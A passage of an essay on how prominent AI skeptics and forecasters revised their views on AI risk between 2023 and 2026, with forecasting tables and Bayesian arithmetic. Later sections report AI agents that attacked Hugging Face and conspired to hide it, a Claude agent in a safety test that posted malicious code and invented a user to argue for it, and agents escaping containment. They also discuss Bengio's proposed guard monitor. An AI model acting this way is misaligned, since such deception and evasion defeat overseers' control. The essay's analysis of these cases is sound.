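| AI causes two growing disasters, the second with 100,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% | Has not happened |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10% | METR has not announced this |
| AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.10% | No known case |
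| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1.0% | 0.02% | Awaits a new survey |
| Top superforecasters expect a technology that could cause extinction by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | Awaits a new survey |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 19% | 0.20% | 0.10% | Close |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% | Riemann hypothesis proved in November 2026; no formal ruling |

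The most alarming events would raise the skeptics' estimate about tenfold, to roughly 1%. Their low starting point also limited how much they could expect to move, because a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% can't put the chance of later reaching 1% above 10%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

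The second event in the table would do most to reduce disagreement. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was the tester the participants had in mind. Take a pair near the middle of the range, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake to only 0.22%, so they would be further apart. If it did not, Yael would fall to 19.4% and Blake would barely move. Combining their views gives a 22% chance that METR finds the abilities, so the expected gap is

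0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 percentage points,

compared with 22.7 at the start. The best question they found would thus remove about one point of disagreement, and would do so mainly by reassuring Yael if nothing happened.

The mathematical event is the one that has most clearly occurred. Its list of problems included the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The study left a panel to decide whether prompts to an AI had produced the key pieces of a solution. There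 appears to be no formal ruling, but a yes seems likely. The concerned group had given such a solution only a 10% chance, and the skeptics had thought it more likely. The skeptics had also given slightly higher odds that AI would write long programs without bugs. So low expectations of AI do not explain why the skeptics stayed calm, at least for these two abilities.

In the table, the skeptics' median estimate of the risk is 0.12% if a machine solves one of the most famous problems in mathematics and 0.10% if it doesn't. The gap between these figures overstates the change the skeptics expected, because each is a separate median for the group. When Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much each person expected to learn from the event, the median for skeptics was zero, so at least half of them had said in advance that it would not change their estimate of the danger.

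The forecasting case is harder to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their 2025 essay that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that AI forecasters couldn't compete, but he reversed himself a year later. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a public forecasting competition that August, though he works with a company that makes one.

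Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that one widely quoted claim that AI has matched the best human forecasters compares the latest AI with human forecasts collected in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells the services of superforecasters, but it is right that a fair comparison needs AI and people to forecast at the same time. The question in the study requires an AI to beat ten superforecasters on the same hundred questions in 2030, and nobody has run that test. Matching the best people also isn't the same as meaningfully outperforming them, so Narayanan and Kapoor haven't clearly been proved wrong either.

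There appears to be no follow-up showing what the 22 participants think now. One would be valuable, because people may not know what would change their minds. Concerned participants had often said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several then lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers were paying attention. The concerned group also gave contradictory answers about the two disasters in the table. Their median estimate of the risk if the disasters happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour, which is lower than where they started.

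### Forecasts and timelines in 2026

The 2022 tournament's participants have so far underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four such measures, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists had given them 24.6%.

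The institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been on short-run questions of all kinds and how much risk they saw by 2100, so the specialists' better forecasts of AI progress don't show that we should trust them about extinction too. The superforecasters had expected AI to progress too slowly, the specialists had been too optimistic about green hydrogen, and overall the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters' record on AI gives some reason to discount their long timelines, but less reason to discount their views on whether a very capable AI would kill people.

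Newer forecasts have shifted somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports a survey of a standing panel conducted that April and May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

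The assumption makes these dates sound earlier than they are. The experts also gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065, again assuming it comes this century. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach

0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%,

which is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065. Someone who gave all the median answers would therefore put even odds on about 2057. That is still a long way from the 5 to 20 years that Hinton and Bengio named in 2023. The panelists were also predicting what other panelists would say, which isn't quite the same as predicting AGI. The institute had already corrected *Introducing LEAP*, its first report on the panel, after readers found that it had misdescribed the answers to another question framed in this indirect way.

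The panel's judgments of AI's overall importance are better evidence that individuals changed their views, because 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question twice, about nine months apart. They rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But most people's ratings changed by less than a point, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

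Even so, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months. In the same spring survey, 69.8% of superforecasters still expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. Experts estimated only a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The survey that produced these estimates, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than a tenth of the world's population.

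## What the former skeptics said next, and who joined them, 2024 to 2026

Hinton has given much higher estimates than that panel. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years. The experts gave 2% for nearly the same period, and their figure was for the death of only a tenth of humanity, so the gap is wider than the difference in percentages.

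### Hinton's probabilities

In a 2024 talk, Hinton said that he personally put the risk above 50%, but quoted 10 to 20% to allow for people he knew who worried less. *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), an El País interview from October 2026, quoted him in its headline as saying that he was "not a doomer" and saw "a 1% chance it will destroy us". A month later, Siobhan Kennedy of Channel 4 News asked him whether AI might exterminate mankind, and reported in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that he saw "a significant chance of that". He had also used the phrase "a significant chance" in The Spectator in May 2023.

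The 1% looks like a collapse in his estimate, but the headline gives no time span, and the span matters a great deal. If the risk were 1% in every year, the risk over thirty years would be

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%,

which is higher than what he told the BBC. If he meant 1% in total, he has become calmer than the median expert on the panel. "Significant" fits either reading, since most people would call a 1% chance of everyone dying significant. Hinton has never claimed to have a method for producing these numbers, and what he has asked governments to do is probably a better guide to his views.

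In the spring of 2023 he did not sign the letter calling for a six-month pause, which he thought had no chance of happening, but at the end of May he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction. In September 2026 he briefed US senators and told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He wanted the government to have independent evaluators test models, much as regulators check drugs, and said that regulation should act like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. In October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). By November Kennedy was placing him in the "slow it down, fast" camp, which seems to conflict with his view that regulation should not act as a brake.

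Hinton also sounded more regretful than in May 2023, when he said he didn't really have regrets. Booth (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* that he said people might turn out to have been better off never developing AI. Hinton thought it could cause a large incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems.

His reversal has held, and he now asks more of governments. But his account of his earlier view has become simpler. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he told the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he and his peers had worked on the assumption that networks smarter than people would be a good thing. That is hard to reconcile with his views in 2015, when he expected governments to use AI to terrorize people and placed himself in the hopeless camp. He may have been speaking for the field as a whole. He has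 also told this story many times, and people tend to simplify their earlier views as they retell how they changed their minds.

### Machines that care

In 2015 Hinton had allowed one exception, a baby controlling its mother, to his rule that less intelligent things don't control more intelligent ones. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he based a proposal on that exception. He argued that people could not keep superhuman machines submissive, so developers should give the machines something like maternal instincts, and people would survive because the machines cared about them.

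The comparison is more reassuring about survival than about control. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it doesn't decide where the family lives. Hinton seems to accept this. In an interview with The Atlantic that Ma describes, he said that a "very benevolent" superintelligence would push people out of the way only when it had to. But he also said that a machine so much smarter than people would often take control anyway, "because that's the way to get stuff done". Hinton's good outcome would therefore be an existential catastrophe under any definition that includes a permanent loss of control.

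Hinton has described the maternal instinct he wants AI to have, but not how to produce it. In mothers, the instinct evolved over millions of years in which parents who neglected their young left fewer descendants. AI companies mostly train models to complete tasks, and Hinton says the main concern of current systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". A developer could reward a model for caring behavior, but as Hinton pointed out in Toronto, getting a system to give answers people like is not the same as getting it to pursue the goals they intended.

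Hinton has also made a concession to his critics. He told The Atlantic that if someone asked an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, a moderately intelligent agent would conclude that it should get rid of people, while a really smart one would realize that people had asked for this in order to have a better world to live in. Melanie Mitchell had made nearly the same point against the paperclip story. If it is right, the danger of a misunderstood instruction is greatest with a machine that is smart enough to defeat humanity but doesn't understand why nobody would want it to. That range of intelligence is narrow, and there may be no machines in it. The danger from a smarter machine depends on its goals, which is why Hinton would like to give it kind motives.

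### Bengio's guard

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to build his goal-free Scientist AI. Since companies were going to build agents anyway, he proposed using it as a guard. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a program would block the action if that probability was above a threshold. Because the guard would have no goals, it would have no reason to help the agent cheat.

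Even a good guard would be irritating to work with. Suppose that an agent proposes a million actions, of which ten are harmful, and that the guard catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. It will stop nearly all of the ten. It will also block

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

harmless actions, or about a thousand for every harmful one. These numbers are invented, but whenever harm is rare, most alarms will be false unless the guard is extraordinarily accurate. A company whose rival had no guard would be tempted to raise the threshold until the complaints stopped. Bengio had described this kind of competitive pressure in 2023.

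In January 2026 he told Fortune that his optimism had risen by a big margin over the past year because of this research. Nine months later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he urged safety-minded staff to quit. The two statements are compatible because his optimism is about whether anyone can build safe AI. He had said in 2023 that a working method would not be enough without rules to make people follow it.

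If everyone who worries about safety follows his advice to staff and leaves, the people who worry least will decide whether a model is fit to release. But a company that employs respected safety researchers gets their skill and some of their reputation, and can use both to go faster. Hinton, who thinks Anthropic worries more about safety than its competitors do, put the choice to Kennedy as a question. Would you work there in the hope that it gets to superintelligence first, or try to slow everyone down? Bengio has now given his own answer. He has become less worried about the technical problem, but he is still worried about the companies, probably more than before.

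### Hofstadter's correspondents

By the middle of 2025 Hofstadter had received dozens of emails from people who believed that their chatbots had become conscious. Gary Marcus published one of Hofstadter's replies that July in a newsletter, *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*. The emails were much alike. They treated recursion as a holy grail and contained "equations" that multiplied trust by recognition to get alignment. Hofstadter asked what multiplying trust by recognition could mean. He thought the passages read like regurgitated science fiction about conscious robots, and wrote that "the glibness is the giveaway." Being an "I", he wrote, involves having experiences in the physical world, including suffering, joy and the fear of death. He blamed the Eliza effect, as he had when he wrote about Google Translate in 2018.

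The tone differs from that of the 2023 interview, in which he had been willing to credit language models with thinking and some degree of consciousness. In the letter he found nothing that resembled "genuine thinking", but he limited that judgment to the texts the reader had sent him, which were an odd sample. They came from people who had talked to chatbots at length about awakening, and a model in such a conversation will write in the style of stories about awakening. Sejnowski's suggestion that language models mirror the interviewer applies here at least as well as it did to the nonsense questions. The letter is therefore a good answer to the reader, who had offered the texts as proof, but those texts can't show what the models do at their best.

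Hofstadter's reversal on consciousness has softened, but there is no sign that he has taken back his view of how soon machines will overtake people. The letter doesn't discuss timing, and it predates the AI agents and mathematics of 2026.

Aaronson thinks those later results settle one of Hofstadter's central questions. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, a post from September 2026, he recalled learning from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that the secret of intelligence would have a lot to do with self-reference. Engineers had since built systems that beat most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks, without needing to build in anything about self-reference. The models can discuss themselves, but they gained that ability, like all their others, as a by-product of learning to predict text. Aaronson thinks the theory deserves respect but should be abandoned, as phlogiston and the aether were.

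Aaronson allowed that a strange loop might emerge in a model without anyone designing it, and that Hofstadter could still be right about consciousness. He doubted that anyone who hadn't grown up on Hofstadter's book would find this a useful way to think about language models. A commenter replied that the self-reference that matters is introspection, and that it is very hard to tell whether a model is introspecting or making up an account of itself. Aaronson's argument seems to refute the claim that designers must build in the loop, but Hofstadter never clearly made that claim. Aaronson also described Hofstadter as too smart to deny what had happened and linked to a 2023 essay, though the 2025 letter fits that description less well.

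### Aaronson in the autumn of 2026

Of the four, Aaronson has moved furthest since 2023, when he was fairly calm about the 2% chance he gave to extinction. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, September 2026), he described his position as the skeptical one of 2006, honestly updated, and then expressed it as three lines of capital A's.

The week before, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. The 166-page solution concluded that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The case without a force was still open. The solution built on an approach by two human mathematicians, and there was a bitter dispute over credit. OpenAI had spent at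 least $15 million on computing to get it, or 15 times the prize.

Aaronson decided that the Singularity had already begun and was just "wildly unevenly distributed". He still had to unload the dishwasher himself, but he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem. He did not know what to tell his graduate students about their careers. In October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in a day, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove for as long as he had known her. Aaronson reported on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, that their nine-year-old son told her a robot had "cooked" her. She thought the proof read like the work of someone on psychedelics, and she needed an AI's help to get through it.

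On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. The statement is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in Aaronson's field, and researchers had considered it a warm-up for that problem since the late 1970s. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he was waiting for P versus NP itself to be resolved and had no idea whether it would take a day or a year. His confidence that P ≠ NP had fallen from 97% to 95% after AI refuted a related conjecture, and had since risen to 96%. He hoped the "terrifying rollercoaster" would end in a world that he and his children would be glad to live in.

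Aaronson's view had changed greatly since 2008, when he was ready to salute the machines if they turned out to be witty and original. He wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about what the greatest challenge of their lifetimes would be, which is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's view that superhuman AI would kill everyone. A proof that VP ≠ VNP is also not evidence about whether a machine will obey people, so it was reasonable for skeptical forecasters to say in 2023 that a famous proof would not change their estimate of the danger. Aaronson may be reacting partly to losing his own line of work. But he also cited AI agents that broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, which is evidence about obedience.

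### Carlini and the GPT-2 dinner

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who specializes in attacks on machine learning systems, has given one of the more careful accounts of a later reversal. In 2019 OpenAI held a dinner in San Francisco to discuss what its new model, GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, might lead to. Carlini went as Google's representative because he wanted to tell OpenAI that its caution was unreasonable. Carlini (2025) recalled in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that he turned out to be right, since GPT-2 harmed nobody, but "for the wrong reasons". GPT-2 was harmless because it was incompetent, and the people he argued with were worried about the models that would follow it.

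Carlini came to think that being right without good reasons was worse than being wrong with them. Someone who predicts that each new model will be harmless can be right five times in a row and still have no reason to expect to be right a sixth time.

Carlini wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, to make the argument that would have persuaded his younger self. Most of it is about cost. Writing a convincing fraudulent email takes hours or days of research on the victim, so few people bother. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the research costs $200 and that one victim in a hundred hands over $5,000. The criminal takes in $50 per attempt on average, and so loses $150. If a model does the same work for $2, the criminal makes $48 per attempt, even though the model is no better at deception. Carlini noted that the price of using models had fallen about a hundredfold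 in three years. He expected the same change to make mass surveillance cheap. He also gave at least a 10% chance that US unemployment would exceed 10% within five years if nobody intervened.

Carlini regards extinction as more severe than these harms but on the same scale, less likely and further off. He would rather start with dangers that people already find plausible, hoping the rules they adopt will extend to the worse ones. This would be a sensible answer to Gomez and Margaret Mitchell's complaint about distraction, but it depends on having time. Carlini admits that his argument would fail if models went from generally capable to superhuman in days or weeks.

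He had also set aside models with superhuman hacking skills, because they would be so obviously bad that there was little to discuss. But in March 2026, according to a post by Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien for the first anniversary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Anthropic found that its model Mythos could hack about as well as a nation state.

### Commentators

In early 2023 Noah Smith, an economics writer, argued that language models could not destroy humanity because they could only talk. They would have to persuade people to destroy themselves or teach somebody how to do it. Three years later, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* on his blog Noahpinion, he said that this was still true of chatbots but that he had confused the chatbot with the model behind it. Computer code is also a language, and it may even be easier to learn than English because a model can test whether a program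 works. Once models could write and run code without supervision, they no longer needed to persuade anyone.

Smith's greatest fear was now that a terrorist would get an AI to design a hundred lethal viruses and then hack into automated laboratories to make them. He asked GPT-5.2 about this. Its answer was that biology would still impose limits and designers would need to test real viruses, but that even one good enough virus could be a catastrophe. Smith acknowledged that part of his change was less rational. Readers had noticed a gloomier tone in an earlier post, and he explained that his rabbit had been ill.

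In April 2023, Sarah Constantin wrote that machine learning was not on track to acquire the special ingredient of human intelligence, or even of animal intelligence. In *Rethinking AI*, probably written in mid-2024, she no longer believed this and expected the industry to create real minds sooner or later. She changed her mind because of investment rather than any test result. She had assumed that nobody would pay for difficult, unfashionable work such as robots that learn, but then one robot company raised $675 million and another reportedly raised about $300 million. She concluded that she had been wrong about how markets work, and that if the prize is big enough, somebody will eventually be willing to do what is hard, expensive or strange.

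Even so, she was not worried. She still thought that mastering the physical world requires experimenting in it, and that current models lacked the kind of agency that would lead them to protect themselves and gather resources. She had changed her mind only about capability, as Aaronson had at first. Her lack of worry was mostly a feeling, since she said she hadn't thought much about what would follow if the minds arrived.

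Dylan Matthews was swayed mainly by other people's records at prediction. He went to an effective altruism conference in 2015 as a journalist, expecting to hear about malaria nets, and found that most people wanted to talk about AI. He wrote an article for Vox that treated this as a mistake. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews now says it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. He had assumed that if the danger were real, insurers, banks and mainstream computer scientists would already be preparing for it. They turned out to be worse at prediction than he had thought, or less interested in it.

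He therefore gives more weight to the people who took AI seriously early. He points to Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose forecasts at the end of 2024 for 2025 were very accurate, except that they underestimated the companies' revenue. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, while the actual total was heading for $650 to $700 billion. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman also relied largely on forecasters' records in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, published in November 2026.

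It is reasonable to consult track records when you can't judge the arguments yourself, but these records are about how fast AI would improve and how much money it would attract. The Forecasting Research Institute had found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and how much long-run risk they saw. Matthews also picked his experts after seeing how things turned out, and he mentions another group of futurists, the Extropians, whose speculations did badly. He works for a foundation that has long funded research on AI risk, so he has a stake in the answer. His conclusion is modest, in that he still doubts predictions of 30% annual growth and of robot factories in the desert but no longer dismisses them.

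### Ability and behavior

In 2023 people changed their minds because of what chatbots could say. The evidence was a joke for Hinton, analogies for Hofstadter, and GPT-4's reasoning for Bengio. All of it concerned what the systems could do, and it changed how soon people expected advanced AI. Marta, the invented physicist, didn't have to change her view on whether people can control clever machines.

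Some later converts changed that second belief. Fernando Borretti, a programmer, had hoped that making AI safe would be an ordinary engineering problem, because early language models explained human morality fluently and were too weak to do much damage when they failed. In *The Education of a Doomer*, from September 2026, he blamed the loss of that hope on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. He thought that since about 2024 this had made models more capable but also harder to understand and more inclined to pursue the reward at the expense of what people wanted.

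Borretti had also assumed that people would want to stay in control. He gradually lost this belief as he watched people hand over their writing, then their programming, then their decisions. He came across a paper arguing against the use of language models in mathematics that he thought a language model had written. This suggests that people might give machines power voluntarily, though it doesn't show that a machine would seize it.

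The most dramatic evidence came from agents. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton says they had been told to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and that they cooperated and conspired to hide what they did. Field reports another case from a lecture by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. During a safety test, a Claude agent posted malicious code to a public software project. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent invented a user to argue on its behalf. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test with the model's cyber safeguards off, says no harm resulted.

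Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that current training methods produce systems that will escape control once they are able to. They might expect an incident like the one at Hugging Face with 90% probability if that is true, and still with 30% probability if it is false, because companies make mistakes and the task involved breaking into software. The incident is then three times as likely if the worry is right, so the odds should rise from 1:9 to 3:9, and the probability from 10% to 25%. Three independent incidents of the same strength would multiply the original odds by 27 and raise the probability to 75%. The incidents of 2026 weren't independent, because they involved a few companies that train their models in similar ways, so a reasonable person would end up somewhere between 25% and 75%.

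That is a bigger change of view about control than a proof or an explained joke could justify, but it is also easy to overdo. Soon after the attack came to light, an employee of an AI safety organization wrote *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*. The writer had put p(doom) at 5 to 15% and had "scoffed" at the idea that an AI would try to escape from a lab during an evaluation. The writer now regards a serious loss of control as the default, but admits to forming opinions largely on "vibes". Some change was certainly warranted, since agents had done what had seemed ridiculous. But the post also says that everything will probably still be here in fifty years, and it gives no new p(doom).

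### From worry to calm

Announcements from people who became less worried are harder to find. The concerned group in the 2023 forecasting project became slightly less worried, partly because governments had started to pay attention. Alex Turner, who had helped prove one of the best-known theorems about power-seeking, argued in his 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that several standard arguments for an AI takeover are unsound, though he did not dismiss the risk entirely. Smith became more worried overall but ranked robot armies low among his concerns. He thought that AI would need people to act for it in the physical world for years, and that if one company's AI sabotaged the world's tractors, another company's AI could probably repair them.

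The post about the swarm came from someone who had also spent years getting calmer. Yudkowsky's list of reasons for doom had frightened them in 2022. After more reading, they found moderate views more sensible, and by 2025 the book by Yudkowsky and Soares seemed "silly". This was a real change of mind by somebody who followed the subject closely, but the post mentions it only as background to the writer's later alarm.

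There may be a lot of unreported calm of this kind, and simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose that somebody at 10% thinks there is a one in five chance that the coming year's news will push them up to 30%. For today's estimate to be consistent, they must expect to drop to 5% otherwise, because

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

Among a hundred such people with sound judgment and different news, about twenty would triple their estimate and eighty would halve it. The twenty would be more likely to publish essays, because most of the eighty would have had an uneventful year, and few people write about that. In reality everyone gets much the same news, and 2026 was an eventful year. But in a quieter year such as 2024, a reader who counted only the essays could easily have concluded that worry was growing when it was falling.

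## Were the skeptics' stated conditions sincere?

When Oren Etzioni said "Show me the evidence" in 2015, he implied that the right evidence would change his mind. A skeptic who names a particular result makes the same promise in a form that other people can check. A stated condition is sincere if the speaker would change their view once a machine met it. An insincere condition needn't be a lie, because the speaker may expect to change their view and then not do so.

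Nobody can see whether a skeptic would honor a stated condition until it is met, and often it never is. In 2018 Hofstadter said he would bow out when a translation program produced a witty verse novel in English. Five years later he reversed his view of AI without saying that any program had done so. His reversal doesn't show whether he meant what he said in 2018, because he had never promised to wait for such a novel before changing his mind.

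### What counts as evidence of sincerity

A reversal is better evidence that a condition was sincere if more of the following are true:

- The skeptic stated the condition before a machine met it. Someone who has already changed their mind can easily pick out, from everything they once said, the remark that the machine proved wrong.
- The condition was specific enough for a stranger to tell whether a machine had met it.
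- A machine clearly did meet it.
- The change of view followed soon afterwards, which leaves less time for other causes.
- Admitting the mistake cost the skeptic something, such as a theory, a reputation or an income.

| | What they said | On record beforehand? | Specific? | Met? | What followed | Cost of admitting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter (chess) | Only a program with general intelligence could beat anyone | Yes, 1979 | Yes | 1997 | He had dropped the marker in 1996 | Some |
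| Hofstadter (translation) | He would bow out for an artistic verse novel | Yes, 2018 | Partly | No known case by 2023 | He reversed anyway in 2023 | High |
| Hinton | AI would not explain why a joke is funny for a long time | Only in his later account | Fairly | 2022 | He reversed about a year later | Mixed |
| Bengio | No known condition | – | – | – | He reversed in 2023 | High |
| Aaronson | No known condition | – | – | – | He changed his mind by 2022 | Some |
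| Noah Smith | Implied that a dangerous AI would have to act by itself | Yes, 2023 | No | Gradually, 2023 to 2026 | He became more worried by early 2026 | Low |

Nobody in the table meets all five tests. Hinton may come closest, but nobody has produced a record of his joke test from before PaLM passed it, and he needed a second argument, about copies that share what they learn, before he went public. It is also hard to tell how painful his admission was, because if human-level AI was near, then neural networks, which he had believed in since 1972, had worked. The painful part was the danger, which the joke test did not measure.

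Bengio had argued in print that reasoning would need new ingredients, so GPT-4 counted against his position. But he doesn't seem to have said that he would start to worry if a system reasoned well without them. Aaronson's "Write your comment" was a joke that contained a forecast. He came closer to a promise in 2009, when he said that people who thought superhuman AI was near would be sensible to become obsessed with it. When his own expectations changed, he went to work on AI safety, roughly as he had recommended.

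Smith's case shows why a condition should be specific. In March 2023, he argued in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* that language models had no plausible way to end humanity, because they ran only when prompted and could only talk. He compared them to the old gag of a fake hand in a sleeve, where people see the hand and assume there is an arm. He allowed that "some sort of autonomous multi-functional AI might be able to do it", which amounts to a condition, but he didn't say how autonomous it would have to be. His wording fits two accounts of how quickly he responded. Auto-GPT, a crude agent, appeared that same spring, so a strict reader could say that he took three years. A more generous reader would date the condition from the arrival of agents that could do useful work unsupervised, in which case he responded within months.

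### What to conclude when a machine passes the test

Hofstadter's claim about chess and Deep Blue's victory seem to lead to a startling conclusion:

1. Only a program with general intelligence could beat anyone at chess.
2. Deep Blue could beat anyone at chess.
3. Therefore Deep Blue had general intelligence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who accepts the second premise but rejects the conclusion has to give up the first, as Hofstadter did. People who had expected him to be impressed could accuse him of moving the goalposts, but simple arithmetic supports his position.

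Suppose that before the match someone is 90% sure of the first premise. They are also 99.99% sure that Deep Blue has no general intelligence, because its builders can explain exactly how it chooses a move. Once it wins, these two beliefs can't both be true. If the beliefs were independent and the win was about equally likely in each remaining case, we can compare the two main possibilities:

- The premise is wrong and Deep Blue has no general intelligence: 0.10 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.1
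- The premise is right and Deep Blue has general intelligence: 0.90 × 0.0001 = 0.00009

The first is about 1,100 times as likely as the second. Someone who had been 90% sure that chess required general intelligence should now be almost certain that it doesn't. The numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds as long as people are much surer of how the machine works than of what the task requires.

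That is not the case with language models. Suppose that someone is 90% sure that only a system with real understanding could explain a new joke, but only 90% sure that PaLM has none. They can't be as sure as they were about Deep Blue, because nobody can trace how 540 billion parameters produce an explanation. When PaLM explains the joke, the same two possibilities come out equal, at 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 and 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. There is also a 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 chance that PaLM understands even though the task didn't require it. The probability that PaLM understands is then

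(0.09 + 0.01) / (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01) ≈ 53%,

up from 10%. Someone who responds to PaLM exactly as Hofstadter responded to Deep Blue, by deciding that explaining jokes must be mechanical after all, is claiming to know more about PaLM than anyone does.

As Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* in 2017, some markers will fail as the chess marker did even if every skeptic is honest. People are unsure how much thought each task requires, so the first impressive tasks that machines manage will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Yudkowsky therefore thought that Deep Blue had mostly taught people about chess. He drew a different lesson from AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Its designers had used fairly general learning techniques, and he took its success as a sign that such techniques would go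 further than he had expected.

### Learning and evasion

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem more than a century ago. A scientist can't test a hypothesis on its own, because every prediction also relies on other beliefs, such as how the instruments work. When the prediction fails, the experiment shows that at least one of these beliefs is wrong, "but where this error lies is just what it does not tell us" (Duhem, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge, arguing that people can keep any belief "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs.

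The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples from astronomy. Newton's theory failed to predict the orbit of Uranus correctly. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier kept the theory but questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit didn't fit the theory either, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the sun. But Vulcan does not exist. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and nobody explained the orbit properly until Einstein developed general relativity.

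Both rescues were honest, so keeping a belief after a failed prediction doesn't prove bad faith. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) argues that purely rational reasoning can make people's beliefs robust in this way. But Neptune and Vulcan also suggest that an evasive rescue can be recognized by its lack of a testable prediction. Astronomers could test both proposals by looking for the planet where it was predicted to be, and they found Neptune but not Vulcan.

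By this standard, Tomaso Poggio's first reply about Google's captioning network was evasive, because he did not say what a network that really understood a picture would do differently. To his credit, he saw the problem and asked how anyone could decide whether a network understood.

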